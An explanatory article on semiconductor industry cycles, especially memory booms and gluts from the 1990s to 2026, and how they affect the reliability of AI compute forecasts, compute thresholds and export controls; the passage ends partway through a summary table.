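# Semiconductor industry cycles and the reliability of AI compute forecasts, compute thresholds and export controls

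## AI compute, the chips behind it and the rules that count it

In a chip cycle, semiconductor sales, prices or investment rise above their long-run trend and then fall below it. The semiconductor industry has gone through these cycles since the 1970s, with the widest swings among makers of memory chips. The industry now also supplies the computing power, or compute, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Many forecasts of AI progress start from how much compute chipmakers will deliver, and several governments have rules that refer to amounts of compute or to the chips that provide it.

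Forecasts for 2026 illustrate the difficulty. *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025), by World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), forecast worldwide chip sales of $975 billion for that year. WSTS is a non-profit organisation of chip companies that compiles the industry's monthly shipment figures. Twelve months later it raised the forecast to $1.803 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Memory accounts for 88% of the increase, with forecast sales rising from $295 billion to $1,023 billion. WSTS raised its forecast for logic chips, the category that includes AI processors, by only $74 billion.

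Higher prices account for far more of the jump in memory revenue than higher volumes do. In April 2026 the market research firm Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue to rise from $216 billion to $633 billion within the year. It expected prices to rise by 125% for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and by 234% for NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. If prices multiply by at least 2.25 while revenue multiplies by 2.93, the physical quantity sold can grow by about 30% at most. Prices kept rising, and at the end of August DRAM cost 4.4 times as much as a year earlier and NAND nine times as much, according to a Korea Eximbank report covered in IANS's *Global chip market projected to exceed $1.6 trillion this year* (2026). The near-doubling of the sales forecast is therefore a badly misleading measure of growth in the world's new computing power.

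### From arithmetic to chips

An AI model is, in physical terms, a very large set of numbers, and training is the process that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. The work consists mostly of multiplications and additions. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP that its training took:

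training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved in practice × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format. A hundred thousand of them, running at 40% of that peak for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth for notable AI models of all kinds at 4.1 times a year since 2010. Most of that growth came from larger machines, the biggest of which now contain more than 100,000 AI chips.

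Developers use compute for experiments and inference (running finished models for users) as well as for training runs. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and about half to research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon from different factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the three most important inputs. The first is the logic die, which does the arithmetic. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design logic dies, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the logic die and feeds it data at high speed. HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The third is advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts the logic and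 memory side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin wiring layer with shorter, denser connections than a conventional package. TSMC calls this process CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

A shortage of any one of these holds back the finished chip, but AI companies can increase their supply of some more easily than others. The most advanced logic wafers also go into smartphones and personal computers, and the four American designers took only about 11% of them in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid other customers for more. HBM and CoWoS serve AI almost exclusively. Even after TSMC expanded CoWoS output, the four designers still took 80 to 85% of it, and in the second half of 2025 they took nearly all the world's HBM. They had no other large group of customers to outbid, so they had to wait for new capacity. HBM is also the most expensive component. Its share of the designers' spending on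 components rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025, as each chip came to carry more of it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and its later B300 has 288.

Memory is the most cyclical part of the semiconductor industry. One company's standard DRAM does much the same job as another's, so buyers choose largely on price and suppliers' prices move together. Most logic chips have a particular design and a narrower set of customers, which makes their prices steadier. New memory factories take years to build, and until they open, a surge in demand mainly raises prices. According to WSTS, memory sales rose by 79% in 2024 and logic sales by 21%, while sales of analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage, fell by 2%. WSTS estimates that memory sales will grow by 345% in 2026 and logic sales by 55%. Logic was still the larger category in 2025,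 with $302 billion of sales against $223 billion for memory, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry on track to hit $1 trillion in sales in 2026*, but memory now brings in more than twice as much as logic.

This cycle affects AI through HBM. HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies, and the companies that make it are also the leading makers of ordinary DRAM. Capacity used for one is unavailable for the other, so a shortage in either soon affects both.

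### Forecasts, thresholds and export controls

A compute forecast estimates how much compute will exist at some future date, or how much of it one developer will have. One simple method starts with spending. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), spending on AI infrastructure grows by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which implies that compute grows about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3). Compute roughly tripled in 2025 on similar growth in spending, so the article estimates growth of two to three times. A forecast for a single developer also requires an assumption about that developer's share, which for OpenAI was between 10 and 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In both cases, the forecaster assumes that factories can turn the money into chips at roughly the expected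 price. When a component runs short, part of the extra spending goes to higher prices, and the budget buys less compute than the calculation implies.

A compute threshold is a quantity of compute above which a legal duty or restriction applies. Most thresholds count training compute, so a developer whose model took more than, say, 10²⁵ FLOP may have to notify a regulator, test the model or publish a safety plan. Thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can estimate the FLOP before training begins, whereas a model's abilities become clear only afterwards. But the threshold stays fixed in law while the industry changes. In December 2026, the technology investor David Sacks warned that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could raise costs and pointed out that the leading models already stood at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, EconoTimes reported. Legislators who set a threshold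 are therefore guessing about supply, because compute above the threshold must stay expensive enough for the rule to cover the intended developers and few others. The cheaper chips become, the sooner more developers will cross the threshold.

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of specified goods to specified countries or buyers, or requires a licence for it. The United States controls sales of advanced AI chips to China and has extended these controls to HBM. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2024 alone, before the HBM restrictions took hold, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion. Such controls depend on few companies making the product and on the excluded buyer being unable to make its own soon. They also work more smoothly when the sellers can do without the lost sales, which depends on the state of the market. In 2025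 American chip designers were buying nearly all the available HBM, so the memory makers had little trouble replacing their Chinese customers. In a glut, when capacity exceeds demand at prevailing prices, the same rule would have left them with unsold stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Export controls explain only part of this difference, since most of the largest buyers are American companies.

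### Revenue, price, deliveries and installed base

Discussions of chip supply often slide between four quantities, which can grow at very different rates and sometimes move in opposite directions.

Chip revenue is the money chipmakers take in over a quarter or a year. WSTS reports this figure, and newspapers usually mean it when they describe the size of the chip market. Revenue equals price times quantity, so a rise in revenue alone doesn't show whether prices or quantities rose. Revenue also includes sales of many chips unrelated to AI. In August 2026 Gartner (2026) attributed 36.5% of the year's semiconductor revenue to AI data centres and the businesses around them.

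Prices of ordinary memory are easy to compare over time, because a gigabyte of DRAM this year is much like a gigabyte last year. Prices of AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), are harder to compare. A new model can cost more than its predecessor and still make computation cheaper if its performance has risen by more than its price. Epoch AI therefore also calculates performance per dollar, by dividing the combined computing performance of the chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. The price of renting a chip can rise even while the performance per dollar of new chips is improving. In the first months of 2026, the hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30%, which Epoch AI attributed above all to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

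Deliveries are the chips that reach buyers in a given period. Counting chips can mislead, because one chip may do several times the work of another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts each type into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each with about 2.3 times the peak of an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the number of TPUs shipped by Google's supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that, across the industry, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by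 a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 the factor was about six, by Epoch AI's count. These are estimates from company accounts, press reports and analysts' figures, and their 90% confidence intervals typically span a factor of about two.

The installed base is the stock of AI chips in working use. It lags behind deliveries because chips take time to install in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Total available capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so most of the stock is less than two years old.

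Because AI chips last for several years, the installed base can keep growing when deliveries stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of sold compute tripled in 2025, so roughly 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents arrived that year. Another 13 million in the following year would increase the stock by two-thirds, and half as many would increase it by a third, ignoring the small number of chips that owners retire. To triple the stock again, however, chipmakers would have to deliver 40 million, three times as many as in 2025. A fall in deliveries therefore affects the accuracy of a forecast that extends the recent growth rate much more than it affects the amount of compute already in use.

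A chip cycle clearly changes revenue and prices, as the memory figures for 2026 show. It is harder to tell from sales figures how much it also changes deliveries, and through them the installed base. The reliability of compute forecasts, thresholds and export controls depends on the size of that effect and on which of the four quantities each of them relies on.

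## Why chip supply overshoots demand

Memory makers must decide how much capacity to build years before they know what the chips will sell for. High prices lead several of them to build at once, and the new plants may then open together after demand has weakened. Other industries with long production times, from pig farming to shipping, go through similar cycles. During the severe chip downturn of the early 2000s, the economist Kenneth Flamm listed additional features of chipmaking that make its swings deeper, in the National Academies' *Roundtable on Models for Cyclical Industries*.

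### Inventories, learning and sunk costs

Chips lose value quickly because better products soon replace them, so chipmakers can't respond to a weak year by storing part of their output, as copper producers can. Flamm argued that chipmakers therefore have to sell what they have as fast as they can, so a fall in demand soon lowers prices.

Chipmaking also has a steep learning curve. Flamm put it at close to 70%, meaning that unit costs fall by about 30% each time cumulative output doubles. After three doublings, a chip costs about a third of what it did at first. For military aircraft the usual estimate is 85 to 90%, a saving of only 10 to 15% per doubling. Chipmakers save by fitting more chips onto each silicon wafer and by raising the yield, the share of those chips that work. A company that cuts production in a slump gives up some of this learning and may face higher costs than its rivals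 when demand recovers.

Flamm thought the curve had already flattened somewhat, though good evidence was hard to find. Progress in DRAM has certainly slowed since. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) write in *Memory Mania* that DRAM density has only about doubled over the past decade, compared with roughly a hundredfold gain per decade when progress was fastest. They conclude that DRAM prices now depend more on added capacity and the balance of supply and demand than on falling production costs.

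The largest commitment is the fabrication plant, or fab. Most of its cost is sunk, so the owner can't recover it by closing or selling the plant. A mid-sized fab cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion when Flamm spoke, and its resale value was low. Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026) reports that in August 2026 SK Hynix approved 35.2 trillion won (about $25 billion) for its second DRAM fab at Yongin and 19.1 trillion won (about $13 billion) for a NAND fab at Cheongju. The Yongin plant is only loosely comparable with Flamm's mid-sized fab, because it has more than a million square metres of floor space. In a discussion of Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Texas, Lapedus's *Foundryecosystem Report* gives $20 billion as the popular estimate for a leading-edge plant and suggests $55 billion or more. The building accounts for only 20 to 30% of a plant's cost, according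 to Quartz (2026).

### The wait for a new fab

Flamm considered the time it takes to build a plant an overlooked cause of the industry's wide swings. A company that decided to build during a spike in demand would not reach mass production for a year and a half to two years, and the spike might have passed by then.

The wait for a new fab is now longer in most places. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* puts the time from the start of construction to volume production at 28 to 32 months in East Asia, 40 to 50 months in Europe and more than 50 months for some fabs in the United States. Semiconductor Digest reports shorter times from the fab builder Exyte: about 20 months for one very large plant in Taiwan, 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. Exyte's American figure runs from permitting and design to the first wafers, which come before volume production.

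SK Hynix's latest projects fit the East Asian range. The company expects to open the first cleanroom (the dust-free hall where it makes chips) at Cheongju in December 2028, 28 months after its board approved the money, and the first at its second Yongin fab in June 2029, 34 months after approval. It then has to install equipment and raise yields. Extra spending can speed up the process only a little. During the current shortage, SK Hynix brought forward the opening of the first cleanroom at its first Yongin fab by three months, to February 2027, according to Argus Media's *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026).

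American projects can slip by years. When Micron broke ground in Idaho in 2022, Evertiq reported that the company aimed to start DRAM production there in 2025. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the expected date for the first wafers. Micron has also bought an existing plant in Taiwan, which avoids most of the construction, but it still expected to wait more than a year for meaningful shipments from that plant.

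Long lead times turn small forecasting errors into large ones. Suppose a company expects demand to grow by 20% a year, but demand grows by only 10%. Capacity planned one year ahead will exceed demand by 9%, and capacity planned three years ahead will exceed it by 30%, because the error compounds (1.2³ ÷ 1.1³ = 1.30).

### Why makers keep producing in a glut

Patel and colleagues note that chip suppliers are better off running wafers as long as they can sell the output for more than its cash operating cost. The money they spent on the fab is gone whether or not they run it. Suppose a memory chip costs $10 to make, of which $6 is its share of the cost of the fab and $4 is cash spent on materials, power and wages. At a price of $7, the maker reports a loss of $3 a chip. If it stopped production it would lose the full $6, so it does better to keep producing at any price above $4. Prices in a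 glut can therefore fall well below the full cost of production before makers have a reason to stop producing.

The newest plants are the last to cut back, because they make the most advanced chips at the lowest unit cost. Flamm's figures show that in the 2001 downturn, capacity utilization for 8-inch wafers, the leading size of the late 1990s, fell from above 90% to between 70 and 80%. Production lines for features smaller than 0.2 micron, then the latest technology, still ran as close to full capacity as they could.

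Memory makers do cut production in severe slumps. Patel and colleagues estimate that they use about 95% of their capacity in the strongest booms and as little as 50% in deep downturns. In 2023 Micron started nearly 30% fewer wafers than at its 2022 peak, according to Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle*. Cutting production may be more profitable today than in the 1990s, when about twenty companies made DRAM and a small producer that reduced output would have lost sales without moving the price much. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now take about 88% of DRAM revenue, so each has far more influence over the price. But memory makers sometimes keep selling even when prices fall below cash cost. In early 2009 the research firm iSuppli found that DRAM makers had been doing so for more than a year.

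Output can also grow after demand has weakened, even if no new fab opens. Memory makers regularly move their lines to a new process generation, or node, which fits more bits on each wafer. Samsung's 1c DRAM node produces about 70% more bits per wafer than its older 1a node at the same yield, according to Patel and colleagues. If a company moved half its wafers from 1a to 1c, its output would rise by 35%. It could then cut wafer starts by a fifth and still produce 8% more memory (1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08). Companies continue these moves in downturns because the new node also lowers the cost of each bit, and the extra output adds to the glut.

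A new node adds less supply at the start, when yields are low, and its long-run contribution is shrinking too. Micron cited smaller gains in bits per wafer as one reason DRAM supply would grow only a little over 20% in 2026. Chipmakers that once got much of their growth from better processes now need to build more fabs to grow, which makes supply slower to respond.

### The cobweb model

The standard model of such cycles came from farming. American pig farmers bred more pigs when prices were high, and prices fell when the extra pigs reached the market. The economist Mordecai Ezekiel, who had studied these farmers in the 1920s, set out the general theory in 1938. It is called the "cobweb" theory because the path of prices and quantities looks like a cobweb on a supply and demand chart.

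Let P be the price of a unit of memory and Q the quantity that makers can produce. Each period lasts as long as it takes to build new capacity. Buyers will pay

P = 120 − Q

and makers choose their capacity by looking at the previous period's price:

Q = 60 + 0.8 × (P_last − 60)

At a price of 60, makers supply 60 units and buyers take all of them, so nothing changes. Suppose a brief surge in demand pushes the price to 100, and makers plan 32 extra units, which brings capacity to 92. The surge is over by the time this capacity opens, and buyers will take 92 units only at a price of 28. Makers then cut capacity to 34.4 units, and the price rises to 85.6. They expand again, to 80.5 units, and the price falls to 39.5.

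Substituting the second equation into the first gives a simple rule for these swings:

P − 60 = −0.8 × (P_last − 60)

Each period's gap from the normal price is 0.8 times the previous gap, in the opposite direction. The swings halve about every three periods and eventually die out. If the response were 1 instead of 0.8, they would repeat forever, and if it were above 1, they would grow.

| Period | Price if response is 0.8 | Price if response is 1 | Price if response is 1.2 |
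|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shock) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 85.6 | 100 | 117.6 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 20 | below zero |
| 4 | 76.4 | 100 | – |

The response can be compared with 1 here because the price falls by one for each extra unit. In Ezekiel's more general version, the swings shrink if supply is less elastic than demand (reacts less to a given change in price) and grow if it is more elastic. The equations can't hold for very large swings, because they produce the negative price in the last column. In practice, makers would stop producing before the price fell below zero.

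The model simplifies the chip industry in two ways that matter. First, its capacity drops from 92 to 34.4 units in a single period, whereas a real fab lasts for many years. A real glut therefore tends to end when demand grows to meet existing capacity, which may take longer. Second, the model has only one shock. In Flamm's account, new sources of demand arrived repeatedly, starting with personal computers in the early 1990s, followed by the internet and wireless communications. Each new source can start another round of swings before the last one has died out, so the cycle can be permanent even if the response is below 1.

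Silicon Almanac has built a simulation in which makers keep track of the capacity already on order. Demand grows by 2% a quarter, apart from one year-long surge of 7%, and makers order more than they expect to need whenever the price is high. If new capacity is available at once, the price settles within 10% of production cost after 15 quarters. If new capacity takes two years to build, the price is still moving between 0.77 and 1.31 times cost in the last four years of the simulation. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from real market data, but the simulation shows that a building delay can sustain a cycle even when makers have a reasonable idea of underlying demand.

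### Do firms see the cycle coming?

The makers in the cobweb model are slow to learn. They expect a high price to last, see it collapse and then expect the low price to last. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, the cobweb cycle led the economist John Muth to the idea of rational expectations. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), Muth proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory.

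In the example, this removes the cycle. A maker who understands the model knows that if everyone expects a price of 100, everyone will build and the price will be 28. A forecast of 60 is the only one that comes true when all makers act on it. So makers build 60 units, and the price returns to normal as soon as the surge passes.

Even modest caution makes the price swings much smaller. Suppose makers move their forecast only halfway towards the latest price, a form of what economists call adaptive expectations. After the shock they expect 80 and build 76 units, and the price falls to 44 instead of 28. They then lower their forecast to 62, and the next price is 58.4, almost back to normal. Under this rule the swings die out for any response below 3. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* recounts how each change in economists' assumptions about expectations changed the conditions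 for a stable market.

Chipmakers do look ahead. In September 2022, Micron and SK Hynix were both starting new memory fabs although demand was down (AnandTech, 2022). SK Hynix said its new fab, M15X, was for an upturn it expected in 2025. It had planned to break ground that October, but in April 2024 it announced that it was about to start. It had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won in 2023. Losses of that size leave less money for construction, which may be why investment follows current prices even at companies that expect a recovery.

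Muth assumed that competition would favour firms with rational expectations. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* points out that this works only if better forecasts are worth what they cost to make. Muth did not explain how a producer could learn to make them without knowing every relevant feature of the market. A memory maker gets few chances to learn, since it may see the results of only three or four major building decisions in a decade.

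Shipping offers a test, because shipowners also order expensive equipment years before they can use it. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, examined whether owners extrapolate too far from a surge in demand and whether they overlook the ships that competitors will order in response. It found good evidence that they extrapolate too far. Investors valued ships as if high earnings would fade much more slowly than they did. If owners also overlook competitors' orders, poor returns should follow heavy investment. The data pointed that way, but the effect was not statistically significant, so the thesis rejected the hypothesis. That seems too strong, since a weak result in one sample doesn't show that the effect is absent.

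The three large memory companies announce their fabs publicly, so they can hardly overlook each other's plans. They seem more likely to overbuild because they all misjudge how long a boom will last.

Firms may also overbuild without making any mistake. At the same National Academies meeting as Flamm, the economist Ariel Pakes observed that part of a firm's gain from an investment is market share taken from its rivals. The rivals lose what the firm takes, so this part of the gain adds nothing for the industry as a whole. Each maker can therefore have good reason to add a fab even if all of them would earn more by building less. In that case, firms would build the excess capacity even if they foresaw the glut.

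### Double ordering and the bullwhip effect

Chipmakers also look at their order books, which can be even more misleading than prices. In a shortage, buyers often order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers, known as double ordering.

Suppose ten computer makers each need 100 memory modules a month, but suppliers can deliver only 800 in total and divide them in proportion to orders. Each buyer gets 80. To get 100, each orders 125 the next month, but since they all do the same, each gets 80 again. Suppliers are now filling only 64% of each order, so each buyer raises its order to 156. Orders now total about 1,560, although the buyers still need only 1,000. Suppliers who trusted the order book would nearly double their capacity when an increase of 25% would be enough. Once supply does reach 1,000, the buyers get all they need and withdraw the extra orders. Orders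 then fall by more than a third with no change in actual demand.

Swings in demand also tend to grow as they pass up the supply chain, from retailers to component makers and then to equipment makers. This is the bullwhip effect, and it can occur even when everybody orders honestly. For example, a chipmaker might have 100 machines of one type and replace a tenth of them each year. If demand for its chips rises by 10%, it needs 110 machines and orders 20, ten as replacements and ten as additions. If demand then stays level, it orders only 11 the following year. A 10% rise in chip demand has made machine orders double and then fall by almost half. If chip demand had instead returned to its old level, the company would have ordered only one machine that year.

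The best direct evidence comes from the equipment makers at the end of this chain. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers 3,031 orders that one of the world's largest chipmakers placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The chipmaker first placed nonbinding "soft" orders for equipment it intended to buy, sometimes two years or more ahead. It usually confirmed an order only three to six months before delivery, and only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm purchases.

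The chipmaker had a strong incentive to order too much. Industry observers put the cost of a one-hour delay in installing new capacity at more than $100,000, while cancelling a soft order cost the chipmaker nothing directly. But Terwiesch and colleagues found that suppliers delivered later to the chipmaker if it had often cancelled orders or changed delivery dates, and that cancellations lengthened the delays most during upturns. The chipmaker in turn cancelled more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Inflated orders therefore slowed deliveries, which gave the chipmaker a reason to inflate its orders further.

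The study covers a single, unusually powerful buyer. Its period also includes the start of the 2001 slump, so many of the cancellations must reflect a real fall in demand. The chipmaker had only one supplier for each type of machine, so it could not have placed duplicate orders with competing suppliers. The 47% of orders that it cancelled therefore shows how unreliable early orders were, and only part of it was deliberate exaggeration.

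*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, by Cohen, Ho and colleagues, suggests why equipment suppliers don't simply build what customers ask for. One supplier's behaviour implied that it treated a cancelled order as about twice as costly as a delay, and holding unsold equipment as about three times as costly as a delay, so it waited before starting work. This caution limits the supplier's losses but lengthens the wait for new chip capacity in a boom.

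There is less evidence on memory orders specifically. Patel and colleagues report that double and triple ordering was widespread during the pandemic, when memory makers found it hard to tell real demand from panic buying. In the cobweb model, inflated orders make producers respond more strongly to a shortage, which makes a large overshoot more likely.

### Why the theory can't date the next turn

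The theory explains why chip supply overshoots. High prices encourage building, the new capacity arrives late, and makers then have good reasons to keep running it even when prices are low. It is much less useful for predicting when a boom will end. A full cobweb cycle, from one high price to the next, takes two building periods, or roughly five to eight years at McKinsey's lead times. But Patel and colleagues find that earlier memory booms tended to peak and turn within one or two years. Inventories, cancelled orders and moves to new nodes all change the balance of supply and demand faster than new fabs do, and each has its own delay.

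The strength of the response is just as uncertain. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 turns a fading cycle into a growing one, and economists have no reliable way to measure it in advance because it depends on what makers expect and how much cash they have. Patel and colleagues say the elasticity of the memory market is constantly debated. The model also leaves out new sources of demand. The announced fab opening dates, from 2027 to 2029, roughly indicate when more memory will become available, but not whether AI companies will by then want more or less than the new plants can supply.

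The order of events is more predictable than the dates. In the worked example, the lowest price coincides with the largest output, 92 units, and output falls sharply one period later, after makers have cut investment. Similarly, a collapse in memory prices would at first leave buyers with plenty of memory. The greater risk to physical supply comes a few years later, if demand recovers before makers have started building again. In Patel and colleagues' account of the 2010 memory boom, suppliers had slashed investment after the financial crisis and had little new capacity when smartphones and cloud computing took off.

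## Fifty years of booms and busts, measured

Memory revenue can fall in a glut because prices drop, makers ship less, or both. Makers report their average price and their bit shipments (the quantity of memory sold), which helps separate the two causes.

DRAM gets cheaper even in good years, so price falls in a bust should be compared with the usual decline. From 1978 to 2012 the price per bit fell by an average of 33% a year, or 55% over two years, according to *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018), an analysis by the market research firm IC Insights. From 2012 to 2017 the average fall was only 3% a year. That figure is unusually low because the period ended in a boom, but better production methods do now lower prices much more slowly than before. A 60% fall in one year, which was severe in the 1990s, would therefore be even further from normal today.

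### Windows PCs and the glut of 1996 to 1998

In the early 1990s, PCs running Windows needed far more memory than the text-based machines they replaced. The DRAM in an average PC rose from 1 or 2 megabytes to between 4 and 8, Patel and colleagues write, while PC sales were also growing quickly. Memory makers had added little capacity during the previous downturn. In 1993 and 1994 most of their fabs ran at full capacity and still couldn't meet demand, and the leading makers kept well over half of their revenue after production costs. Companies then announced about 50 fab projects in 1995 and 1996. By 1996 the shortage had become a glut, and prices fell by more than 60%.

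During the glut, the price of Micron's main product, a 4-megabit DRAM chip, fell by 78% between December 1995 and August 1996, the company told investors. In the financial year to August 1996 it shipped 77% more megabits than the year before, and its memory revenue fell by only 3%. The next year, Micron reported, its average price fell by about 75% and its shipments more than tripled, so memory revenue fell by 21%.

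Micron tripled its shipments without opening a new fab. It had started building a large memory plant at Lehi, Utah, in fiscal 1995, but suspended most of the project indefinitely after spending $612 million. The extra bits came mainly from larger wafers, better yields, smaller versions of existing chips and a new 16-megabit chip. According to IC Insights' *A New Era for DRAM Bit Volume Growth* (2014), DRAM bit volume across the industry grew by more than 70% a year from 1994 to 2000, so buyers received far more memory every year of the glut.

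The glut lasted because makers responded to a surplus of one generation of chips by producing more of the next. Dataquest's market research report *DRAM Supply/Demand Quarterly Statistics* (January 1998) found that capacity still clearly exceeded demand two years after prices began to collapse. Shipments of the ageing 4-megabit chip had fallen by a third during 1997. Korean and Japanese makers had raised production of 64-megabit chips, which were already oversupplied, because the surplus of 16-megabit chips was even larger. Taiwanese companies planned big increases in 16-megabit output despite the Asian financial crisis.

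Dataquest expected supply and demand to balance around the end of 1998 if chipmakers held back investment. Micron's average price fell by a further 60% in fiscal 1998 and 37% in fiscal 1999. Over three years it fell by about 94%, compared with 70% under the long-run trend.

### The crash of 2001

The internet boom lifted demand again in the late 1990s. In fiscal 2000 Micron sold 142% more megabits than the year before, at an average price 3% higher, although the price usually fell by a third each year. Then growth in PC sales slowed or stopped, and in March 2001 the United States entered a recession.

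Micron's average memory price fell by about 60% in fiscal 2001, and by the final quarter it was 85% below its level a year earlier. The company was selling memory for less than it cost to make. Shipments rose by about 50%, but revenue still fell by 38%. Production grew faster than shipments, so Micron's inventory of finished and part-finished memory, measured in megabits, more than doubled.

The rest of the chip industry cut back harder. The total area of silicon wafers bought by chipmakers, a rough measure of activity across all types of chip, fell by 29% in 2001 (Electronics Online, *Silicon industry revenues fell to $10.4 billion in 2001*, 2002). In the third quarter it was 43% below its level a year earlier (Semiconductor Digest, *SEMI reports 3Q silicon wafer shipments*, 2001). These figures can exaggerate the fall in chip output, because chipmakers can stop buying wafers and keep making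 chips from their stock. They also miss gains in bits per wafer, the main way Micron increased its output.

### Smartphones, cloud servers and the slump of 2019

The 2008 financial crisis caused an even sharper drop. In the first quarter of 2009, silicon area was 57% below its level a year earlier, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments decline*. For 2009 as a whole, area fell 18%, and it rose 40% in 2010, according to figures in *2019 Global Silicon Shipments Dip From 2018 Record High* (2020) by SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials. DRAM bit volume grew 21% in 2009, 47% in 2010 and 51% in 2011. IC Insights' *Market Dynamics, Technology Hurdles Reduce DRAM Bit Volume Growth* (2015) describes the 2009 growth rate as an all-time low.

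Patel and colleagues date the next boom, driven by smartphones and cloud computing, from the second half of 2009 to the second half of 2010. By November 2010 the contract price of a common type of DRAM had fallen about 46% from its peak earlier that year. They attribute the boom's early end partly to the growing share of memory that went into phones. Phone makers were sensitive to price, and an industry standard adopted in 2009 left suppliers with little to distinguish their products. Bit volume grew rapidly throughout, so the bust was almost entirely a fall in prices.

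Demand from servers drove the next boom. IC Insights reports that the DRAM market shrank by 8% in 2016 and grew by 77% in 2017. The number of bits sold rose by 20% and the price per bit by 47% (1.20 × 1.47 = 1.76). The price rise was the largest in any year since 1978, just above the 45% rise in 1988, when a shortage followed the 1986 chip trade agreement between the United States and Japan. In late 2018, new supply arrived while the large cloud companies slowed their purchases. Micron (2019) reported that its revenue for the year to August 2019 fell by 23%, from $30.4 billion to $23.4 billion.

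The evidence on volume in 2019 is less direct. In the quarter to May, Micron's revenue was 39% lower than a year earlier, but its cost of goods sold was only 4% lower. If the cost of making each bit had fallen at all sharply, Micron must have sold more bits than a year earlier. Charges for idle equipment or unsold stock could also have kept the cost figure up, so these figures suggest that volume rose but don't prove it. Silicon area fell by 7% in 2019, which Neil Weaver of SEMI's silicon manufacturers' group blamed on a soft memory market and customers returning inventories to normal.

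### The pandemic boom and the bust of 2023

Lockdowns in 2020 raised demand for PCs, servers and games consoles. Memory makers had been cautious about new fabs since the slump of 2019, and the pandemic delayed their equipment deliveries. DRAM prices peaked in 2021. Buyers then had more memory than they needed and spent much of the next two years using it up.

This bust brought the largest losses. Micron (2023) reported a net loss of $5.83 billion for the year to August 2023, after a profit of $8.69 billion the year before. Its DRAM revenue fell by 51% and its NAND revenue by 46%, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). Micron expected the industry to produce fewer bits of both DRAM and NAND in 2023 than in 2022, but it expected demand for DRAM bits to grow by around 5%, with inventory covering the difference.

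Part of the cut in production was permanent. Micron moved some of its idle machines to newer process nodes, which need more steps per wafer, so the same machines could process fewer wafers. It expected its wafer starts to stay well below 2022 levels "for the foreseeable future" and assumed that its rivals had lost capacity in the same way. The total area of silicon wafers shipped for all types of chips fell by 14% in 2023, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Fall in 2023* (2024). In 2025 it was still 12% below the 2022 record (SEMI, 2026), even though demand for AI chips was booming.

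### Lower prices or less memory?

| Bust | What ended the boom | Prices and revenue | Memory bits | Silicon area, all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | Overbuilding for Windows PCs | Micron's price down 75% in fiscal 1997 | Industry up more than 70% a year | – |
| 2001 | End of the internet boom | Micron's price down 60%, revenue down 38% | Micron up 50% | Down 29% |
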